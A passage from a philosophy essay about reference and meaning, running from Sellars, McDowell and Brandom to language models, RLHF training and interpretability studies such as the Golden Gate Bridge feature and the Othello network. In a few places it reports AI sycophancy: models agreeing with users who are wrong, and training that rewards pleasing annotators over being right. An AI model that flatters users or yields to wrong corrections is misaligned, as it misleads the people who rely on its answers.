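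McDowell's defender could say that Le Verrier relied on other thoughts, such as the thought that some planet inside Mercury's orbit was disturbing it. Those thoughts are general and don't need Vulcan to exist. But this is Russell's analysis again, and it fits badly with the way Le Verrier kept the name "Vulcan" while he changed the descriptions, which the classificatory account allows.

The woman who hallucinates the cube reaches towards the empty table to stop it from falling. Sellars can say that she had a •that cube will fall• thought, of the same kind as one she might have had in front of a real cube, and that it made her reach. McDowell can say that she reached because it seemed to her that a cube was about to fall. If we want to explain only her behaviour, these explanations are equally good.

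But McDowell's explanation raises the question of how the appearance itself can be of something. It was an appearance of a red cube, not of a green pyramid, but there is no cube, so this "of" can't stand for a relation to one. He can answer that we understand the bad case through the good one, as we understand counterfeit money through real money. A forged ten-pound note isn't related to any particular genuine note, and we call it a ten-pound forgery because of what it resembles and what it might pass for. This answer is sensible, but it sounds very much like classification by a sample.

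The two cubes give us a reason to mention an object when we say which thought Anna had, while the empty table gives us a reason to say what a thought is of without mentioning an object. We can accept both, since "a thought of that cube" can locate a thought among a person's dealings with the world as well as classify it. But if we do, we accept that a relation to an object cannot explain aboutness in every case, and that general kinds of role are not always enough.

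### Whether the world has the structure of reasons

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argued that facts are what we think when we think truly, so the world we perceive is within the reach of concepts. On his view, the woman who sees the cube can see that it is red, and what she sees is a fact. She doesn't merely see an object and then have to apply concepts to it. Sellars, who held that picturing relates objects to objects, wouldn't count facts as part of the world in this way.

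Sellars's reasons come from his nominalism. He held that nobody can be aware of kinds, properties or facts as such without having a language. He also held that talk of kinds, properties and facts is really talk about the roles of words, a view Ryan Simonelli discusses in "Sellars's Ontological Nominalism". The two views are easy to confuse. The first concerns awareness and allows the world to be full of properties before we learn about them, while the second seems to leave only tomatoes, tables and cubes, together with people who talk about them.

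Brandom has moved the other way. In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2025), he and Ulf Hlobil argue that the relations that make something a reason for or against something else have a counterpart in the world. Horty (2026), reviewing the book, describes Brandom's long-standing approach as combining inferentialism and expressivism. Expressivism here is a view about what logical words are for. People can treat "This is scarlet" as a reason for "This is red" before they have the word "if". The word lets them say that one follows from the other, so they can discuss whether it does.

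Le Verrier's work on Mercury provides an example of the relations in question. Take these claims:

- Mercury's orbit shifts faster than the known bodies account for under Newton's theory.
- Newton's theory is exactly right.
- Only the known bodies affect Mercury's orbit.

Nobody could be entitled to all three commitments. *Handout for Lecture 1 Reasoning and Representing*, which sets out the parallel, calls a collection of commitments incoherent, or "out of bounds", when a person can't be entitled to all of it, so its definition concerns what people may accept.

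The counterpart in the world uses states instead of commitments. A verifier of a sentence is a state that makes it true, as the tomato's being red makes "The tomato is red" true. Two or more states can be combined into a larger one, which logicians call their fusion. Some fusions are impossible, such as the fusion of a tomato's being red all over with the same tomato's being green all over. Let Γ be a collection of sentences and *A* another sentence. Then the definition is:

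Γ is incompatible with *A* if and only if, whichever verifiers we choose for all the members of Γ and for *A*, their fusion is an impossible state.

If Γ contains the first two claims about Mercury and *A* is the third, no possible state makes them all true. So the same sentences are incompatible whether we start from what people can be entitled to or from how things can be. Implication can also be described in both ways. One claim implies another when nobody can be entitled to accept the first while rejecting the second, and also when no possible state makes the first true and the second false.

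A careless astronomer can accept all three claims about Mercury, although he ought not to, but they can't all be true of Mercury. Brandom expresses this difference by saying that a person *should not* have incompatible commitments, while an object *cannot* have incompatible properties. He thinks the same conceptual content can take both forms, and calls this view conceptual realism.

Conceptual realism attributes only relations of implication and incompatibility to the world, so a planet can have conceptual structure without reasoning. The handout takes the distinction between these relations and reasoning from Harman. People reason when they change their minds, but implication and incompatibility don't determine which change they should make. Faced with the same incompatibility over Mercury, Le Verrier gave up the third claim and looked for Vulcan, while Einstein gave up the second.

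If this is right, a true thought and the fact that makes it true have, in a sense, the same content. The thought that the tomato is red excludes the thought that it is green, just as the tomato's being red excludes its being green. Brandom could then say more than he did in 1994 about how the world determines what is correct. The standard of correctness would no longer come only from how each scorekeeper distinguishes what is so from what people believe.

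But the match in structure can't determine by itself what a particular thought is about. If we swap "red" with "green" and "scarlet" with "emerald" throughout the tomato example, red and green still exclude each other, and each narrower colour still implies a broader one. That small pattern therefore doesn't determine which word applies to tomatoes. This is Newman's objection to pure structure again, though now it is about reasons instead of marks on paper. The definition above avoids the problem by starting with an assignment of verifiers to sentences. To explain why people's sentences have those verifiers, we would need to describe what prompts people to speak, and perhaps particular cubes and planets.

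### From "metalinguistic" to "mind-dependent"

In a May 2026 paper on Sellars and Kant, Brandom objects to the step from "metalinguistic" (about language) to "mind-dependent". Sellars treats talk of properties, necessity and the categories (very general concepts such as substance and cause) as metalinguistic. For example, he thinks that when we say anything red must be coloured, we are endorsing the inference from "red" to "coloured". Kant held that the mind contributes the categories, and concluded that we know things only as they appear to us. It might seem that a follower of Sellars should similarly conclude that nothing was necessary or impossible before there were speakers.

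Brandom drew a distinction in *Tales of the Mighty Dead* (2002) that helps explain why this doesn't follow. One concept is sense-dependent on another if we can't understand the first without understanding the second. One thing is reference-dependent on another if it can't exist unless the other exists. Suppose we define a beautiful sunset as one that would please people who saw it. Nobody could understand "beautiful" in this sense without understanding "please". But a sunset could have been beautiful before anyone was there to see it, because it would have pleased anyone who had seen it.

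Similarly, even if we can't understand what a law of nature is without understanding what it is to make and criticise inferences, there could still have been laws before anyone made inferences. Neptune was pulling Uranus off the path it would otherwise have followed before there were astronomers. We use our own words and standards of inference to say this, but it is about a time when neither existed.

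Sellars had made nearly the same distinction when he separated the order of knowing from the order of being. The step Brandom objects to would be Sellars's failure to apply this distinction to necessity and properties.

A nominalist can accept this and still ask what conceptual realism adds. If "It is impossible for the tomato to be both red and green all over" endorses a rule for our words, then saying that the world contains an impossible fusion of states may only endorse the same rule in grander language. Brandom can reply that using a rule isn't the same as talking about it. An umpire who calls a ball out relies on the rules of tennis but is talking about where the ball landed. This reply answers anyone who infers that impossibility depends on our minds, but it doesn't show that the structure we find in the world explains the structure of our reasoning.

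A classification of thoughts by what they are about can therefore be metalinguistic without making its subject matter depend on language. When we call something "a thought of Neptune", we use one of our words to pick out a kind of thought. But Le Verrier could have had a thought of that kind even if nobody had ever written about him, and Neptune would have existed without the thought or the writing. The dependence on language that Sellars described is in how we say what the thought is of.

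The new parallel between thoughts and states is not, however, the relation that earlier philosophers were looking for. "A planet inside Mercury's orbit is disturbing it" has verifiers, in Hlobil and Brandom's sense, even though none of them obtains. If having a content *consisted* in being related to such states, thoughts would often be related to something merely possible, and we would again have to explain what kind of thing that is. The name "Vulcan" adds the difficulty that Meinong faced. Kripke argued that, since there is no Sherlock Holmes, we can't say of any possible person that he would have been Holmes. Likewise, many different planets could have moved inside Mercury's orbit, and nothing seems to make one of them Vulcan and the others merely similar to it. A biographer can still recognise Le Verrier's thoughts as thoughts of Vulcan from his calculations and the dates on which he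 told people to watch the sun.

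## 2022–2026: whether language models have a place in the linguistic network

When someone asks a chatbot which planet Le Verrier expected to find inside Mercury's orbit, it prints "Vulcan". The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Philosophers were arguing about whether such outputs mean anything well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question urgent.

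The best-known reason for doubt comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language, above all to what speakers intend to communicate, so a system that receives only form can't learn meaning. Many replies have tried to supply the missing relation, and Rhee (2026) describes two in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people had already used the words in the training text to refer to things, and they think a model can inherit that reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière require a model to have internal states that carry information about the world and have been selected for doing so, which is close to Millikan's view of the bees. Rhee thinks the debate relies too heavily on a picture in which each word hooks onto one thing.

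The picture fits "Vulcan" badly, because Le Verrier's word was no more connected to a planet than the chatbot's is. Sellars never wrote about language models, but on his account we should ask whether the chatbot's word is a •Vulcan•, that is, whether it does the job that our word does. If it does, it doesn't also need a link to an object. On his analysis, classifying a word this way even settles what it refers to, so if a model's "Venedig"s are •Venice•s, they refer to Venice. Objects still matter, since responding to red things is part of the job of "red".

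### Three moves, with and without a camera

Sellars divided a word's role into moves from the world into language, moves within language, and moves from language into action. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* recommends examining language models under these three headings but doesn't do so.

Moves within language are the least disputed. Given "The tomato is scarlet", a model will continue with "so it is red" and not with "so it is green". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) relies heavily on such inferences to argue for applying Brandom's inferentialism to these models. Programmers used to write rules of logic into AI systems, but a language model can go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without being given the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that the inference is material. This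 is a little hasty, because the network may have learned something equivalent to the premise. Models can state the premise when asked, and they can use "if", "all" and "not" in sentences that nobody has written before. By the standard of "Mental Events", that is at least a beginning of logical form, which the deer in the smoke lacked.

Models also seem to do more than repeat what they have read. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a line from Shakespeare without its last word: "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". Someone who has memorized the sonnet can supply "viewest". But most models can store only a small fraction of their training text, so they usually need another way to work out which word fits.

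A model trained only on text makes no moves from the world into language, since a user's question is already language. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing "Apples are red" throughout the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would presumably repeat the error, and it would never encounter an apple that could correct it. They infer that such models do not represent the world. But a child whose books all contained the same mistake about a fruit she had never seen would repeat it too, and we would say she was wrong about the fruit. The sentence "Apples are red" also appears in the real training text because people have looked at apples.

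A text-only model is more like a woman blind from birth. She can't respond to the look of a tomato with "red", but she can infer "red" from "scarlet", and she waits at the kerb when someone tells her that the light is red. For most purposes we would classify her "red"s as •red•s. A text-only model is in her position with every word, whereas she can pick up the tomato. Brandom distinguishes strong inferentialism, which counts the circumstances that prompt a word as part of its role, from hyper-inferentialism, which leaves them out. Arai and Tsugawa think that text-only models fit only hyper-inferentialism, but that models which take images could fit the strong version. Sellars's view is also strong, so by his standard a text-only model's "and"s are better candidates for •and•s than its "red"s are for •red•s.

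The leading systems of late 2026 accept images, run programs and act through other software. Given a photograph of a tomato, such a system can print "The tomato is red" and conclude that it is probably ripe, which is much more than the parrot's single response. It can also run a program that measures a file and then report the file's size, and that report depends on the file rather than on what anyone has written about it.

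Moves into action have changed in a similar way. When a text-only model prints a recipe, a person still has to cook it. A system with tools can print "I'll delete the duplicate" and then issue a command that deletes the file. Another program carries out the command, much as nerves and muscles that don't understand the shopper's decision to take the red tomato carry it out. This parallel weakens the objection that the command is only more text. If the act regularly follows the resolution, the system does what Sellars required of his robot. It remains disputed whether anything in the system is an intention, as the shopper's resolution is.

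The robot started by detecting things, and nobody told it anything. Language models started from what people had said, a source of belief that Gauker accused Sellars of neglecting, and were given cameras and tools later. Sellars had no reason to object to this order, since he denied that a learner must have words for things before she can start learning the rest of language.

### A bat in the window

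Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words mean nothing because meaning requires intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment, but most of us would say that her statement was false. Her intention therefore helps determine what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural. They argue more generally that any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to tie it to one of them.

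Like Chisholm, Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the meaning of words by the thoughts behind them, but they don't require those thoughts to be conscious. Sita has a concept for each kind of bat, and she intends the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to speak. They think models have nothing comparable. The software first cuts text into pieces that often aren't words. Engineers call these pieces tokens, in a different sense from the philosophers'. Each piece gets a number, and the network learns which pieces are likely to follow which. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the network encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about.

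That is true only of the first step. Arai and Tsugawa explain that current networks then represent a word differently in different contexts, so "bank" in a passage about rivers differs from "bank" in one about money. If the same happens with "bat", and the difference affects what the model prints, the model has something like Sita's two concepts. Evidence from inside the network could therefore count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They anticipate this objection and reply that a model's internal states could also be interpreted in many ways. But so could Sita's, unless something fixes what they represent. On their account, her unspoken beliefs contain units that correspond to things and vary as those things do. This makes the beliefs rather like maps, and Newman's objection applies to maps until we say how somebody uses them.

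Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against explaining meaning by role. Suppose that "and" gets its meaning from the rules that take us from *A* and *B* to "*A* and *B*" and back again. An AND-gate, a component that outputs a signal only when both its inputs have one, has the same structure but doesn't mean anything. The rules give us conjunction only if *A* and *B* have propositional content, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have shown a model's outputs lack. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the structure alone is enough. But Sellars requires *A* and *B* to be sentences with roles of their own, which the gate's signals lack. The dispute is about whether a model's outputs have such roles, so the example adds little to the argument about intentions.

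Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a harder case for the Sellarsian, a language they call English\*. Its speakers write exactly the texts we write but mean something very different by them. A model trained on those texts would be identical to ours, so its outputs don't seem to depend on what the words mean. For a text-only model this is a serious objection. But if English\* speakers make all the same inferences we do, Sellars would expect the difference in meaning to show up in what prompts their words or in what they do. Perhaps they say "red" when they see green things. A model trained on their photographs and captions would then differ from ours.

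Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why chatbots seem to make sense. They compare a chatbot to an ant that accidentally traces "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand. A passer-by can read the trail only by pretending that somebody wrote it, and they call what she finds there ersatz meaning. But the ant can't answer if she asks which kind of bat is meant. A chatbot can say that it is the animal and suggest opening the window, so its sentence, unlike the ant's, belongs to a pattern.

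Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects more generally to making intentions a condition of taking part in language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" probably doesn't intend her mother to recognise her intention, which Paul Grice's analysis of meaning requires. That seems right about Grice, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye require much less, and the child may well meet their condition.

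### Six positions on reference

Søgaard separates inferential meaning, which concerns relations among pieces of language, from reference to things. He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth:

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference through internal structure | Reference through links with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no | no |
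| Internal structure | yes | yes | no |
| Chains of use | yes | no | yes |
| Chatbots only | yes | no | only with human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | yes | yes | yes |

Søgaard's test for inferential meaning is whether a model has a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations, such as that cars are vehicles. For reference, he also requires that this network line up with some independent representation of the world, and that the match explain why the model performs well. He thinks there is evidence of both inferential meaning and reference. For instance, researchers have built bilingual dictionaries without any translated text by matching the arrangement of words that a network learned from one language with the arrangement learned from another. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only inferential meaning.

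On Sellars's account, a procedure that pairs "rot" with "red" because they have similar places in two patterns comes close to a mechanical test of whether "rot"s are •red•s. It connects the two words with each other, but not with red things such as tomatoes. Søgaard's other evidence, that the arrangement of words in a language model resembles the arrangement in systems trained on images, is more relevant to reference. Even there he claims only what he calls weak reference, which is reference to a representation of the world and not directly to the world.

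He answers Newman's objection by pointing out that the distances between words in the network are fixed and that the network uses them in its inferences.

Søgaard rejects the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer. If a model were already so good at conversation that the feedback changed nothing in it, the models before and after training would be identical, yet on that view only the second would refer to anything. If people then copied both, whether a copy referred would depend on which model it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. Millikan could accept it, since she has to say something similar about the robot assembled by accident. Sellars would classify the outputs of both models alike, because he appeals to what a system is disposed to do.

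Søgaard also thinks that links with people can't be enough for understanding language. If they were, a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would understand language. He allows that these links matter more for some words than for others. A proper name may depend on a chain of earlier uses, while a colour word may depend more on its place among other colours. This is plausible, and it fits Sellars's view that "and", "red" and "Neptune" do very different jobs.

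### Meaning something and answering for it

A different objection draws on Brandom. Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) supports and extends the article named in its title. Both follow Brandom in holding that words have content only within a practice in which people keep score of one another's commitments. Language models produce outputs that fit the patterns of this practice, but on this view they only simulate assertion, because fitting a pattern isn't following a rule.

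Sambrotta considers two ways of avoiding this conclusion. A chatbot might assert things on somebody else's behalf, as a spokesman does, but it usually speaks for no identifiable person or body. Or it might be at an early stage of asserting, like a small child. He rejects this too, because he thinks the model responds to a different sort of norm, which concerns only what words tend to occur together.

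The word "statistical" supports Sambrotta's argument less than he suggests, since we could also describe people's habits with "red" statistically. His stronger point is that nobody holds the model to what it prints, and the model doesn't hold itself to what it prints either.

The two sides also disagree about what would count as evidence. Sambrotta says that output alone could never show that a system understands. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs among those who give and ask for reasons if it can take part in that practice, however complicated its internal network. Sambrotta also cites Ryan Simonelli's "Sapience without Sentience" (2026), a recent proposal that a system might have conceptual understanding without being conscious. Sambrotta answers that models also lack standing as parties who can undertake commitments.

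Suppose Sambrotta is right about commitments. Then a model's outputs lack content only if content depends on the commitments of whoever produces them. Brandom ties content closely to commitments, but by 1981 Sellars was willing to classify even a rat's states with our sentences. We can therefore accept that a model's outputs have roles and deny that the model is answerable for them. Leighton similarly distinguishes responding to norms, as a model does when it adjusts to a correction, from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says in Brandom's terms that a model's outputs can lead people to keep score without the model keeping score.

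Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40, when it leaves at 23:10. The sentence is about the train, but it is false. Poibeau observes in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that successful reference doesn't prevent such errors, and therefore turns to commitment and accountability. If the traveller had asked a guard, she could have complained to him. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines can't be responsible for what they tell us, this affects when we can treat their outputs as reasons to believe something. Because the chatbot has usually been right, the traveller can still rely on it as she relies on a thermometer. And if the railway runs the chatbot on its own website, she can complain to the railway, so Sambrotta's objection to the spokesman view doesn't cover every case.

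### Parents and annotators

Sellars's distinction between trainers and learners was about children, but we can try applying it to the training of language models. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model according to what comes next in the text. This is more like overhearing than being taught. Nobody decides whether the text is right, so a common mistake counts as a correct answer.

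Human feedback, which comes later, is closer to what parents do. Arai and Tsugawa describe the usual method. People called annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score. If *r*(*x*,*y*) is its score for answer *y* to question *x*, and the annotator preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, the training reduces

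−ln σ(*r*(*x*,*y*₁) − *r*(*x*,*y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 0, this comes to about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, this comes to about 2.13, so the adjustment is much larger. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

The parallel with ought-to-bes is close here. The annotators have a view of what answers ought to be like, and the developers infer from this what they ought to do. The model's answers are pattern-governed behaviour in Sellars's sense, since they fit the pattern partly because people wanted them to, and the model needn't represent any rule.

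Arai and Tsugawa treat negative feedback as a sanction of the kind that, for Brandom, establishes norms. Sambrotta objects that when we correct a speaker, we treat her as having committed herself to something, whereas developers only adjust a machine. This is a fair description of correcting an older child, but parents also correct a baby who isn't yet committed to anything, and they call her noises words only in anticipation of her learning to speak. So at this stage, training a baby differs from training a machine mainly in what the trainers anticipate.

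The parallel is weaker in another respect. A father who corrects his daughter's use of "red" is looking at the same tomato and wants her to be right about its colour. An annotator chooses the answer he prefers, which may be confident but false. A reward model trained to predict annotators' preferences then does most of the correcting. The language model may therefore learn a standard for pleasing people, which only partly matches the standard for using "red" correctly.

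Developers also publish documents about how their models should behave, and some use these documents in training. A sentence such as "The model should admit when it is unsure" looks like an ought-to-do for the model, but the developers use it as an ought-to-be, from which they work out how to train the model. Sellars's regress doesn't prevent the model from also obeying the sentence as a rule, because by this time the model can already use the language in which the rule is written. But a model that quotes the rule and conforms to it may just have two separate habits. A better test is to change the wording and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Models often pass this test with instructions that a user has just typed, so in this limited sense they can act on a rule as stated. Such documents can't explain how the model's words got their meaning, however, because a rule about admitting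 uncertainty presupposes that the model's answers already mean something.

Sellars's child eventually becomes a critic of her own speech and other people's. Models already do some of the trainers' work. Arai and Tsugawa mention a method in which models, instead of people, evaluate the outputs used in training. A system can also write a program, run it and rewrite it if it fails, without an annotator's help, much as Isabella could revise her map after failing to reach Chicago.

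Whether a model can correct its own use of words is harder to assess. If a user corrects a model's misuse of "isosceles", it will usually accept the correction and use the word properly for the rest of the conversation. But it may also agree when the user is wrong, and a speaker who withdraws whatever anyone challenges isn't holding herself to a standard. The model's weights normally stay the same, so the mistake can return in the next conversation unless the system stores a note or the developers retrain the model.

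Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested something similar with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Muhammad treated the model's short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends as a set of commitments, pressed the model to use more moral language, and then stipulated a finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but Muhammad writes that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". The test covers only one answer from one model, but it is the right kind of test.

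Even if a claim were cleanly withdrawn, it would be unclear who had withdrawn it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that models generate text partly at random, so they can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. Many copies of a model may also be running at once. Suppose one copy outputs "The last train leaves at 23:40" and another outputs "The last train leaves at 23:10". We can classify both sentences by their roles and see that they are incompatible. A person who said both would have to give one up, but here it isn't clear who has to. It could be either of the two conversations, the neural network they share, or the company that runs it, which is the only one of these that could compensate a traveller who missed the train.

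## 2023–2026: saying what an internal state of an AI system is about

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of the company's Claude models that appeared when the model processed a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model kept talking about the bridge. They called the pattern the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and we can understand this name in the same two ways as "a thought of Vulcan". The name may describe a relation between the pattern and the bridge in San Francisco, or it may use our words for the bridge to classify the pattern.

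### Features, probes and interventions

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers, which engineers call an activation, for every piece of the text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the bridge feature, each list had over ten thousand numbers, according to the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers look for patterns across the whole list because a single number usually helps to represent many unrelated things.

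One way to find features is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce activations after passing them through a much larger middle layer in which nearly every unit has to be zero. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million of these units, with only about a hundred active at a time. Each unit corresponds to a feature, which is a particular mixture of high and low activations in the original network. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts and pictures that activate it. They could make sense of just under half of the units, although they relied on Claude itself to interpret them.

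Researchers who use a probe choose the label first. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives an example from grammar. A model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the model's activations contain the information that the subject is plural, researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to separate the activations for sentences with singular subjects from those for sentences with plural ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain that information.

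A model may not use the information in its activations, just as a tree makes no use of the record of past rainfall in its rings. So researchers also intervene by changing an activation and watching what happens to the output. When they erased the information about singular and plural, the model got worse at choosing the right verb form.

Millière and Buckner think theories of representation have converged on two conditions. A state has to carry information about something, and that information has to guide what the system does next. Chalmers makes the same division. He thinks the first condition works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while the second works better for abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. In Sellars's terms, the conditions cover what prompts a state and what it leads to, both parts of its role.

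### What researchers claim when they name a feature

On a relational reading, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge because it tracks the bridge. But other bridges can activate it too, and if it is about whatever activates it, it can never activate in error. The same problem arose with Sellars's robot and the boulder.

We can narrow down what the state is about by looking at what it leads to. If a photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge activates the feature and the model then says that the bridge is in San Francisco, the feature seems to be for the Golden Gate Bridge and to have misfired. If the model instead writes correctly about suspension bridges in general, "suspension bridge" is probably a better label.

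Millière and Buckner describe a more exact test of this kind. Researchers find a sentence with a singular subject that the model wrongly continues with a plural verb, and check whether the probe reads "plural". If it does, they shift the activation towards "singular" and change nothing else. If the model then chooses the singular verb, this is evidence that it went wrong because it misrepresented the subject. Researchers need a standard of correctness before they can run the test, and Millière and Buckner would look for one in the function that training has given the state, much as Millikan would.

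A relational reading also has trouble with things that don't exist. A model that can answer questions about Le Verrier may well have a feature for Vulcan, but there is no such planet for it to track. If we said that it tracks the word "Vulcan" instead, the bridge feature would be about a bridge and the Vulcan feature about a word, even though the same training produced both and researchers would find them by the same method.

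On a classificatory reading, both names use our words as samples. Someone who calls a pattern the Golden Gate Bridge feature is claiming that it plays the same role, in certain respects, as our words "the Golden Gate Bridge". The name doesn't specify which respects. We know that passages and pictures prompt the feature and that it leads to talk about the bridge. We would need more work to find out whether it also helps the model infer "She was in California" from "She drove across the Golden Gate Bridge". Strengthening the feature until Claude can hardly talk about anything else doesn't answer that question.

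Some labels don't use a sample. Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is associated with sycophancy, but Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A courtier who praises the king's poems, for example, may be thinking only about the poems. "The sycophancy feature" could therefore mean a feature that contributes to sycophancy or one that is a •sycophancy•. If the feature is active when Claude flatters a user but not when Claude explains what flattery is, then it contributes to sycophancy but isn't a •sycophancy•.

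### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested labels much more thoroughly. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, and gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese:

- The opposite of "small" is "
- Le contraire de "petit" est "
- "小"的反义词是"

The model completed each sentence with a word for "large" in the right language. The researchers wanted to know whether it did this in one way for all three languages or in a separate way for each.

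The researchers built a stand-in for Claude in which 30 million features replaced its neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and their effects on one another, removed the features that made little difference, and grouped the rest by hand. The stand-in doesn't behave exactly like Claude, so each graph was only a hypothesis. After settling the groups and their labels, they tested it by changing the groups' activity in Claude itself.

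The three graphs had the same overall structure. Features for smallness and features for opposites together activated features that led to a word for "large". Other features detected the prompt's language, partly from its opening quotation mark, and helped to select the word. The multilingual groups contained 27 features, 20 of which were active for all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in all three graphs, so the mechanism was similar in each language but not identical.

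The researchers then replaced one group at a time:

| Features removed | Features put in | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| for opposites | for synonyms | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| for the size aspect of "small", "petit" or "小" | for the heat aspect of "hot" | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| for the language of the prompt | for a different language | the opposite of "small", in the new language |

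The features for synonyms and for heat came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The answer changed only when the synonym features were unnaturally strong, about four times as active as in the original prompt. This threshold was fairly similar in all three languages.

The shared features for "large" still often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on the French or Chinese one. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same kind of shared structure in models that had never been trained on English, so this structure can arise without translation into English.

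### Whether the state is a •small•

The features for smallness play part of the role of our word "small". Words with three different spellings activate them. They lead to a word for "large" when the task is to give an opposite, and to another word for "small" when the task is to give a synonym. When the researchers replaced these features, the answer changed as we would expect from the label. This is much better evidence than a probe alone could give, and it helps explain why "petit" and "small" have similar roles in this model.

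But the prompts mention the word "small" without using it to describe anything. A person can know that "port" is the opposite of "starboard" without knowing which side of a ship is which. Similarly, the features might only indicate that "small", "petit" and "小" are words of a certain kind. They would then function like Sellars's expression "•small•", which classifies words, rather than like "small", which describes things.

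We could test this with sentences in which nobody quotes the word. For example, when a tenant writes that her sofa won't fit in her flat, we could check whether the features are active and whether they help the model suggest a narrower sofa. Lindsey and colleagues didn't run this test, but they did compare ordinary paragraphs on many subjects with French and Chinese translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and they have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Features in the middle layers were much less specific to one language than those near the beginning and the end. So languages share features even when no word is quoted, though this doesn't settle what the features for smallness do.

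Other parts of the role of "small" remain untested. A small elephant isn't a small animal, so a state that led from "Dumbo is a small elephant" to "Dumbo is a small animal" would differ from our word in an important way. The experiment also used no pictures of small things. For now, we can call the state a •small• only with respect to opposites, synonyms and translation. That is enough to explain how Claude answers a vocabulary quiz, but someone who wants the model to pack a suitcase would need to know more. A researcher who calls the state a •small• and one who calls it a marker for words about size may both be right for their purposes, just as two translators can both be right about "oder".

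The step from "small" to "large" also works partly by changing which earlier words the model attends to, and the graphs don't show how that happens. The interventions support the claim that the model makes this inference, but don't fully explain how. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

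### Discs on a board

An earlier experiment, described by Millière and Buckner, examined an internal state that is more like a map. In work from 2022 and 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on written records of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board. Using probes, they could identify from the network's activations which squares were black, white or empty. When they changed an activation so that it represented a different disc on a square, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

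This looks like picturing, the correspondence of structure that Sellars found in maps. A pattern in the network corresponds to a particular square and varies with what is on that square, so it has propositional form, as the circle for a town does. The interventions also help with Newman's objection, because they show that the network's moves depend on one particular pairing of patterns with squares, so we aren't free to invent another.

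In 2024, however, researchers reported that the network seems to work out the position by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following a single, consistent procedure. It could still have a map, since surveyors who use different methods can produce a good one. But the finding gives us reason to expect errors in unusual positions, and to ask how accurate the map is as well as whether there is one.

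There is also no evidence that the network uses its map to try out several moves in advance. Sachs explains that by 1949 Sellars was distinguishing behaviour tied to an animal's surroundings from symbolic activity, which can deal with possibilities that aren't actual. The Othello network seems closer to the first. Claude 3.5 Haiku went further. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. When Lindsey and colleagues put in features for a different last word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70 per cent of the time.

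It is hard to say what the Othello network's map pictures, because picturing requires actual objects and a program can generate a legal game without anyone setting out a board. In that case there are no discs for the map to picture. We can still classify the network's state as a •there is a black disc on e4•, because it leads to the moves that such a disc would permit. So what seemed to be evidence that the state is related to discs may be better evidence that it has this role.

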